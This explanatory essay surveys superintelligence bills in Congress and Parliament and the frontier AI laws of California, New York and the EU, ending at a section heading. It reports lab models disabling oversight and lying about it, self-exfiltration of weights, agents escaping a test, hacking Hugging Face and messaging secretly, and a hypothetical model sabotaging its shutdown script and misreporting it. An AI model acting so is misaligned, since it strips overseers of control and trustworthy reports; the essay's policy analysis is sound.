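# Legislating on artificial superintelligence: the bills, the legal tools, and why few legislatures have acted

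## What superintelligence and loss of control mean, and how a bill becomes law

Artificial superintelligence is AI that would exceed human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, such as analysing data, writing or programming. Since 2025 a few legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom have introduced bills that would ban such AI or make government prepare for it, but none has become law. The laws on advanced AI that legislatures have passed mostly require companies to disclose information, and none of them mentions superintelligence.

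### Superintelligence and the models short of it

The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* gives a plain definition of superintelligence as systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute, a non-profit, launched the statement as a petition in October 2025, and it has since drawn more than 71,000 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon both signed.

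To beat "all humans," a system would have to be better than the best lawyer, the best chemist, and the best person in nearly every other field. Matching a competent lawyer and a competent chemist would not be enough. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat does not qualify either, because it can do only one thing.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that would equal human reasoning, while superintelligence would exceed it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model named Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). There is no agreed test to settle whether he is right. The lack of a test also makes it hard to define what a ban on systems beyond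 AGI would cover, so some drafters define superintelligence by the damage a system could do to a state instead of how well it thinks.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, as Astra clearly was in September 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, applies the label to any model that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released. That threshold changes as new models come out, so if a law used it to impose a duty, a developer might not know whether the duty applied until its rivals had revealed their own models.

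Automated AI research means AI systems designing and building better AI. For example, an agent might propose a new training method, write the code, run the experiment and pick the next one, while its supervisors read a weekly summary. When each generation of AI builds the next in this way, the process is usually called recursive self-improvement. Legislators care about it because it could make AI progress much faster. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international bodies, says that progress before 2030 could plausibly slow, hold steady or accelerate dramatically. Its example of dramatic acceleration is AI speeding up AI research itself. Drafters therefore treat automated research as a precursor, meaning an ability, resource or line of research that a bill restricts because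 it could lead to superintelligence.

### What 10^26 operations means

A developer trains a model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it, and each adjustment takes multiplications and additions. The total number of these operations during training is the model's training compute. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one calculation on numbers with a decimal point.

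The figure 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about four months. Reaching the figure is therefore a project for a large company with a large data centre, and a university laboratory would not do it by accident.

Lawmakers like to use training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. Models trained with more compute also tend to score higher on standard tests, which is why Epoch AI calls compute a useful proxy for capability. The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks". A U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, sets its threshold ten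 times higher, at 10^26. According to Congress Docket, the bill counts "integer or floating-point operations", so developers cannot avoid the threshold by using whole-number arithmetic.

Training compute is becoming a worse proxy, though. Bengio and colleagues noted that improvement increasingly comes from techniques developers apply after the initial training, and from letting a finished model use more computing power on each answer. A training threshold doesn't count the computing power used to answer.

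### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. This could happen with a system whose abilities are well short of superhuman, and a superintelligence might in principle stay under human control. The bills link superintelligence to loss of control because their sponsors doubt that a superintelligence would stay under control.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control narrowly, as scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. A chatbot that threatens a user does not meet this definition, because its operator can still switch it off.

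Researchers distinguish active from passive loss of control, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both. In the active form, the AI system undermines the controls on it, for example by copying itself to outside servers and continuing to run after its operator orders it to stop. In the passive form, people give control away. If a power company let AI run its grid until no employee remembered how to do it by hand, nobody could safely turn the system off. Most of the legal texts address the active form.

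Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for active loss of control: the system has abilities that could defeat oversight, it tends to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the access to do harm. By February 2026, researchers had seen rough versions of the first two in the laboratory. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that training produces) to new servers. Ordinary regulation can most easily address the third condition because it depends on people, and a law can forbid a company to connect a system to a power grid.

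### The legal vocabulary

A bill is a proposed law. Once it has passed, it becomes a statute, or an act. A statute often leaves details for a minister or an agency to fill in through regulations, which bind like law although the legislature does not write them itself.

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the House of Commons in September 2026, contains most of the relevant legal tools. It creates criminal offences, for which a court can convict and punish a person. One offence is working to develop a superintelligent system, either intentionally or with reckless disregard of the risk. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, but the bill also includes failing to give the risk due consideration. Prosecutors find recklessness easier to prove than intent. For lesser failures,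 such as not keeping required records, the bill provides civil penalties, which a company can incur without a criminal conviction.

The same text shows why drafters want regulations. The minister must list computing power as a restricted resource and automated AI research as a restricted objective, and may add others later without a new act. This keeps the law up to date, but researchers have to read the minister's latest list as well as the statute to know what is criminal.

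People may ordinarily do whatever the law has not forbidden, but under a licensing rule an activity is unlawful until an authority approves it, as with new medicines. A pause is a temporary prohibition that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, combines a ban, a pause and licensing. According to Roll Call, it would ban superintelligence outright, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department exists and has issued safety rules, and then require the department's final approval before a company releases a system to the public.

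In practice, people use "ban" and "pause" loosely. The Future of Life Institute's petition asks for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Strictly, this is a pause with no end date, though newspapers called it a ban. Its length would depend on who decides whether scientists have reached that consensus.

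### How a bill passes in Washington and Westminster

In the US Congress, a member introduces a bill in one chamber, which refers it to a committee. Most bills go no further. If the committee sends the bill on, the full chamber votes, then the other chamber, and both must agree on identical words before the president signs or vetoes it. A veto stands unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override it. Bills that have not passed when a two-year Congress ends lapse, and a member must reintroduce them in the next one. The current Congress ends in early January 2027. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, like most bills, has not got past committee. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 29 September 2025, the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation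 Act of 2025*, still lists it at the committee stage.

The UK Parliament also has two chambers, the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords. To become law, a bill must go through a debate on its principles, a line-by-line examination and a final vote in each chamber, and then receive Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval. Its chances depend mostly on who introduces it. A government bill has a place in the Cabinet's programme for the year and specialist lawyers to draft it, and it rarely loses a vote on its principles, according to the official guide *Legislative process*. A private member's bill comes from a legislator without that backing. It goes through the same stages with far less parliamentary time, and one that starts in the Commons needs a backbench peer willing to take it through the Lords, as the Hansard Society points out.

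Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, and few of these become law. Seven of the 192 in the 2019–21 session did, by PoliticsHome's count, and the success rate in the sessions between 1997 and 2015 was generally between three and six per cent. On the day Sobel presented the bill, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support it but were "exploring" narrower measures on national security.

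Even if it doesn't pass, a private member's bill gives ministers a complete legal text that they may later borrow from, and it forces the government to state a position.

### Three degrees of directness

Legal texts approach superintelligence more or less openly, and it helps to sort them by how directly they do so.

- **First degree:** the text names superintelligence and forbids it. Sobel's bill and the Sanders–Casar bill are examples.
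- **Second degree:** the text names superintelligence and orders government to study it or prepare for it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and its list of definitions includes artificial superintelligence.
- **Third degree:** the text regulates frontier models or loss of control and leaves superintelligence unnamed. The EU's AI Act is of this kind.

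Directness should not be confused with strictness. The EU's act already binds companies, while a first-degree bill that is stuck in committee binds nobody.

### Whether to legislate before the thing exists

The case for acting early rests mostly on enforcement. Criminal law works on people who are still able to comply. If a company builds a forbidden system and a court orders its directors to shut it down, the order is useful only if they still can. Sobel told MPs that a superintelligent system could improve itself, replicate itself and resist attempts to switch it off, as quoted in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. A ban that took effect after such a system was built could send the directors to prison without stopping the system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response plans on the difference between cases where regaining control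 is "extremely costly", in which responders still have options, and cases where it is "impossible", in which the outcome can no longer be changed. On this view, the law has to apply earlier, while there are still engineers, chips and data centres to inspect.

Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think AI will never acquire the abilities that loss of control requires, or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the plausibility of loss-of-control scenarios as weak on present evidence. It recommends continued monitoring and better measurement, partly because safety agencies have limited staff and other dangers to watch. In January 2026 the House of Lords heard that the definition and feasibility of superintelligence were still debated, according to Westminster Brief's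 *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Some who accept the danger are also cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for raising the subject but asked for "a more measured approach".

Weak evidence does not refute the enforcement argument, which depends on only a modest chance of an irreversible outcome. But there must still be some reason to think this path to catastrophe is real, because people can describe an irreversible catastrophe for almost any new technology, and legislatures do not ban them all. The laboratory results provide a little support for thinking so.

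Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed, while one that acts too soon may entrench rules that do not work. For example, a legislature could set a threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, on the theory that larger training runs produce more dangerous models, and find a few years later that the dangerous models fell below it.

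## The bills that name superintelligence and how far each has got

Since September 2025, legislators in Congress and the UK Parliament have introduced at least four bills that name superintelligence. Sobel has also proposed an amendment on superintelligence to a cyber security bill.

| Text | Sponsors | Date | Last recorded stage | Treatment of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US) | Hawley, Blumenthal | 29 September 2025 | Senate committee | Orders government to study and prepare for it (second degree) |
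| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (US) | Sanders | 25 March 2026 | Senate committee | Mentions it only among the reasons for acting |
| "Kill-switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Sobel | By July 2026 | Sobel asked the Lords to take it up | Defines it and gives a minister emergency powers (second degree) |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Sobel | 8 September 2026 | Debate on principles set for 13 November 2026 | Forbids it (first degree) |
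| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Sanders, Casar | 23 September 2026 | Introduced | Forbids it (first degree) |

### A testing bill and a building moratorium

The earliest bill, from Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers of the largest models to take part in Department of Energy tests, which would help Congress judge whether such models could reach superintelligence. It would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence, but if one began to look likely, the department would have to propose ways of preventing or managing it. The bill mentions nationalisation as one option. Officials would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight.

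This sequence suits senators who find the evidence thin, because Congress would see test results before choosing any rules. It is also slow, since the bill has been in committee for fourteen months and the 360 days do not start until it becomes law.

In March 2026, Sanders introduced a blunter bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), without a co-sponsor. It would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on product safety, jobs and electricity bills, among other things, and expressly lifted the halt. Companies could still train models in their existing data centres.

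The bill mentions superintelligence only in its opening findings, which would state Congress's reasons and create no duties. There Sanders quotes the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition and a 2023 statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that leading developers would need to coordinate for superintelligence to arrive safely. But the list of dangers before these quotations is mostly about work. Sanders cites ten business leaders and scientists in it, six of them at least partly for what they have said or planned about machines replacing workers. Only Geoffrey Hinton gives odds that AI will wipe out humanity.

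The bill names superintelligence, but its operative clauses would work the same way if nobody had ever proposed building it, so the bill does not fit neatly into any of the three degrees. Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows no action since the Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee.

### What ministers told the House of Lords

Members of the House of Lords raised superintelligence in debate four times between 8 January and 3 February 2026, several months before anyone introduced a bill on it in Parliament. Such exchanges do not end in a vote, but a minister has to attend and answer. The peers who opened the debates of 8 and 29 January both thanked ControlAI for its support.

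In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who speaks for the government on technology, wrote that there was much uncertainty about superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

On 8 January Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked ministers to say publicly that superintelligence threatens human extinction, to prevent its development on British soil, and to champion an international ban. Lord Leong replied for the government that the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests frontier models, had tested more than 30 of them, and that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use" (Hansard, 2026). Under that approach, for example, the medicines regulator would deal with AI in hospitals and the financial regulator with AI in banks.

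Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted to ask whether this gave the developers of general AI a free pass. Leong answered that AI has several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still working out which of them to regulate. He added that he personally thought one bill covering all of AI would be very difficult, because it might miss something. Some peers had asked for a general framework, but Fairfax had asked for a much narrower prohibition, and the difficulty of covering all of AI in one bill is no reason to reject it.

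Clement-Jones's question shows a gap in regulating AI only at the point of use. A model still in training has no users, so a regulator cannot act on it, however dangerous it may be.

The debate of 29 January was about an international moratorium. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, argued that countries had reached agreements in worse times, citing the nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also borrowed an example from Baroness Harding, a Conservative, who had cited the 14-day limit on human embryo experiments earlier in the month. A committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that limit in the early 1980s, when scientists could keep an embryo alive for only about two days, and it has lasted 40 years.

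The Warnock rule, which limits embryo research to 14 days, is a good precedent for settling a limit before the technology reaches it, but it fits superintelligence less well in two other respects. Superintelligence has no agreed test, let alone one as simple as counting days. Britain could also keep to the embryo rule safely even if other countries did not, but a British limit on superintelligence would not protect the country from a machine that escaped control elsewhere.

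According to Hansard, several peers who took the danger seriously still opposed a moratorium or thought it unachievable. After talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Lord Tarassenko concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He wanted ministers to consult on a legal power to make companies open their models for testing, which they now do voluntarily. Baroness Neville-Jones called a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term with Donald Trump in the White House.

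Lord Markham, a Conservative, said that superintelligence would take far fewer resources than a nuclear weapon and be easier to hide, so a unilateral moratorium might hand victory to North Korea or al-Qaeda. The al-Qaeda example is hard to believe, given how much computing power frontier training takes. Markham was objecting to a unilateral moratorium, but Hunt had also asked for an international agreement. The objection is stronger against Sobel's later bill, which would bind the UK first and seek a treaty afterwards.

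In her reply, Baroness Lloyd neither accepted nor rejected a moratorium. She said the government was prepared to take further action but could not speculate about legislation before it was announced to Parliament. She also described the institute's tests and a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI controllable.

On 3 February Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked when ministers would regulate. Leong said that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Lord Ranger, a Conservative, objected that most experts expected artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, if at all. According to Hansard, Leong said that ministers would legislate "where necessary", but carefully, so as not to stifle innovation. He had accepted that the technology might be four years away, so he cannot have been cautious about a law because he thought it was remote.

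In July a peer asked again about plans for AI legislation. The minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The break-in at Hugging Face

That same month OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Sobel wrote in The House article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that the agents had been looking for ways to cheat on the test. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August 2026 and found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

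Sanders and Casar made the episode a central part of their case. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 agents had sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The release says Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged cases in which their AI hacked into other companies' systems.

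Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Lords debates and Sanders's data-centre bill all came before the break-in, so it did not start the campaign for legislation. But it gave the sponsors a real event to point to, where they had previously relied on laboratory experiments and scientists' warnings.

How much it supports a ban is debatable. The agents were not superintelligent. The sponsors reason that companies that cannot contain today's systems will not contain much stronger ones. This is plausible, but someone who agrees could still prefer stricter rules on testing and containment to a ban.

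The incident is more directly relevant to Sobel's other proposal. Working with ControlAI, he had put forward an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order UK data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, as a last resort. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says that more than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment and that it could be the first text to define superintelligence in law. Amending a government bill has a practical advantage over introducing a separate one, because the government has already set aside parliamentary time for its bill.

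In his July article, Sobel urged the House of Lords to take the amendment forward in the autumn and welcomed American lawmakers' consideration of similar powers. He conceded that a kill switch has limits. The Hugging Face case illustrates one of them, because a minister with that power could not have used it during the two weeks when OpenAI itself did not know what its agents were doing.

### Two bans in one month

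Both first-degree bills appeared in September 2026. Sanders and Casar announced theirs on 3 September, before introducing it. ControlAI published its British draft on 7 September, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported, and Sobel presented the bill to the Commons the next day. ControlAI wrote the draft with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

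Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a treaty. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. That is an unusually senior list for a private member's bill, but only about one in twenty members of the two Houses signed. The government still refused to support the bill.

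The Commons set the bill's second reading, the debate on its principles, for Friday 13 November. MPs deal with private members' bills on Fridays, and Ten Minute Rule bills come after those whose sponsors won a place in an annual ballot. If time runs out before a bill's turn comes, a single MP can block it by calling "object".

Sobel wrote in The House that his bill might not deliver an international agreement, but that it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats".

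In Washington, Sanders and Casar present their bill as a way to make AI companies keep their own promises. The September release from Sanders's office quotes Meta and OpenAI as saying they would stop development if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely, and Anthropic as saying it would pause.

The bill did not yet have a number when they unveiled the text on 23 September, Roll Call noted. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, but their employers did not join their statements. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). A Google DeepMind engineer who signed said he was speaking only for himself.

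The ban was proposed at an awkward time, because earlier that week Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. Fortune considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders had shared a platform with Republicans, including Steve Bannon, at a conference on AI that month, but both of the bill's lead sponsors are progressives, while the milder Hawley–Blumenthal bill has one from each party. The proposed ban, like the other two American bills, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

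### Narrower proposals since September

ControlAI has said it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, according to Out-Law. Several politicians have chosen more limited measures. In the week of the Sanders–Casar launch, Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a plan to regulate AI. A few days earlier, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

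The British government had still not settled on an alternative to Sobel's bill a month after rejecting it. Breese (2026) reported on 8 October, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's protection against dangerous AI. One is the lack of a legal power to examine companies' models, which Tarassenko had raised in January. Another is the lack of a "power to stop", which is close to what Sobel wanted from his amendment. None of the ten headings mentions superintelligence. The committee cannot make law, but by convention the government replies to its reports within two months.

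## Laws in force that cover loss of control without naming superintelligence

California, New York and the European Union have passed frontier AI laws that cover loss of control. California's and the EU's already apply, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three mostly leave the developer to decide whether a model is safe enough to keep building, so they contain little of the "power to stop" that the Commons committee found missing in Britain.

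### What California dropped after a veto

California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm, and required yearly outside audits from 2026.

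Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company was using its system in a high-risk setting.

Newsom then convened a working group, which in June 2025 recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Wiener built SB 53 on those recommendations, and Newsom signed it a year to the day after the veto. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's approach "very light-touch" in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and no ban on dangerous releases.

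Legislators cut back even this narrower bill as it moved through the legislature. They removed audits that would have started in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and allowed companies to keep risk assessments of internally used models from the public. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to events that cause harm, which matters for loss of control because the most useful warnings come before anyone gets hurt.

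Newsom's objection about size also applies to SB 53. The law keeps the 10^26 threshold and reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it does not cover a small firm with a dangerous specialised model at all. The crude threshold does less harm in SB 53, though, because the law mainly requires companies that cross it to publish documents.

### The three laws side by side

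The official texts are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps companies comply with the AI Act, and its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models.

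| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 operations; or designation by the Commission |
| Loss of control | A model "evading the control" of its developer or user, with a risk of mass harm | Same as California | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
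| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours on the same condition | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can an official stop training? | No | No | No express power; the Commission can have a released model restricted or withdrawn |

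For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European penalty would be €600 million. The maximum Californian penalty would be $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue even for a company just over the revenue threshold.

### Safety plans that companies write for themselves

SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it would consider a model potentially catastrophic, its use of outside assessors, and the danger that a model it uses internally will get around the company's oversight. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model it releases.

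The law sets no standard for how good the plan must be. According to the Assembly committee, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. But a company must then follow its own plan, and California's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. This rewards vague plans, since a promise only to "consider" a pause is hard to breach. As a partial check, a company that materially changes its plan must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

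The law covers loss of control in its definition of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

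The definition of a reportable incident is narrower still. It includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and any harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true. If a model copied itself to a rented server and ran there for a month without hurting anybody, the developer would have to report it only if the model had used deception to undermine the developer's controls in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

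California gets some information before any harm occurs. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger. That protection may matter more than the penalties, because the law gives no official the right to inspect a model.

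### New York's rewrite

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. She complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

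The changes followed the path California had taken. An early print of the bill on the New York State Senate website barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law has no such ban. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports original penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the legislature also gave up outside audits and whistleblower protections.

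Most of New York's final text repeats SB 53 word for word, but it is stricter in a few places. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. They cannot depart from quarterly summaries of internal risk without the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can also issue regulations requiring further reporting, which California's Office of Emergency Services cannot do.

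New York's law also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it trains a frontier model in the state, since the rule applies to any developer that would "develop, deploy, or operate" one. The developer must renew the statement every two years. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contact people but not how the model behaves, and the office cannot refuse it on safety grounds, as a licensing body could. A developer that develops a model without a statement must pay $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid share of the office's running costs.

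### The European rules

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that models above its compute threshold meet this test, and the European Commission can also designate a model, for example after an alert from its scientific panel, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The Act can therefore cover models below the threshold, as Newsom had wanted a law to be able to do.

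Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, including risks from "development" (RGPD, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). The article does not mention loss of control, but the Code of Practice lists it as one of four risks that every signatory must examine. The other three are mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

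The Code's description is broader than California's because it doesn't require a minimum number of casualties. It covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it names possible causes, such as deception, self-replication, a model's resistance to having its goals changed, and AI systems creating or improving other AI systems on their own. Companies must also consider a model's ability to automate AI research, which is the closest any of these laws comes to the subject of the superintelligence bills.

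A company that follows the Code works through these steps for loss of control:

1. It describes scenarios in which people could lose control of the model.
2. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It compares the result with risk tiers that it has defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable, rest on the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached.
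4. It adds a safety margin, partly because tests can fail to bring out everything a model can do.
5. It goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and start again.

The last step covers development as well as release, so the Code can oblige a company to stop training. But the company defines the tiers, runs the tests and decides what is acceptable. It normally has until the model reaches the market to send its full reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and in some circumstances it has up to 15 business days longer.

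That reasoning is much more detailed than anything the two American states require. The report to the AI Office must explain why the risk is acceptable and what conditions would make it unacceptable. It must include random samples of the model's answers from each relevant test. The company must also describe how it expects to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems to do so, which could give the regulator early notice of automated AI research.

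CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that signing the Code is voluntary. The Act is still binding. *Article 55*, a guide to the provision, says that a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

The European Commission can demand a provider's documents. *Article 93* then lets it ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A recall does little about a model whose weights are free to download, because the provider can't take back the downloaded copies, and it comes too late for a model that has already copied itself elsewhere.

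It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that is still in training. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explained that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55 mentions risks from development, and the Code applies throughout a model's life. The Act may also cover some models that a company never sells. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that the exception for models in purely internal systems does not extend to those with systemic risk.

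### A model that resists shutdown in testing

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue is training a model in California and New York and has already used more than 10^26 operations. It plans to sell the model in Europe and has signed the Code. On Monday its safety team tells the model, in a sealed test, that it is about to be switched off. In 12 of 100 runs, the model edits the shutdown script and then reports that the script is intact. Nobody is hurt, and no copy of the model leaves the building.

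By Friday the company would not have had to tell California anything, even though the model had deceived its developer, because the definition of an incident excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exclusion has a good reason, since companies might run fewer such tests if they had to report every bad result to the state. But it also means officials miss the clearest early warning they could have had.

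The company would still have to follow its own safety plan. If the plan calls for a halt to training after such a result, carrying on could cost it up to $1 million. If the plan calls only for a review by senior staff, the company can resume training the day after the review. It must not publish a materially misleading statement about how controllable the model is. If it assesses the catastrophic risk of using the model internally, it will send the state a summary, perhaps three months later. Meanwhile, a member of the safety team who thinks the danger is specific and substantial can go to the attorney general.

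In New York, the outcome would be nearly the same from January 2027 because the state adopted California's definition of an incident. The company would need a current disclosure statement regardless of the test result. The RAISE Act itself would not protect the safety team. The early print of the bill would arguably have required a report within 72 hours. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the episode gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and it made no exception for tests.

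The EU's Code would require the most work that week. The company would have to take the result into account, probably test more deeply, and decide whether the risk of losing control was still acceptable under its own risk tiers. If it was not, or if the company could foresee that it soon would not be, the company would have to fix the problem before continuing development. It would not need to file an incident report, because no serious incident would have happened. If it already sold a similar model, it might have to update its report on that model.

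So under all three regimes, the engineers could lawfully resume training the following Monday if the company's own documents allowed it. They would not need any official's agreement, and quite possibly no official would know that training had resumed.

### How the laws would treat the Hugging Face break-in

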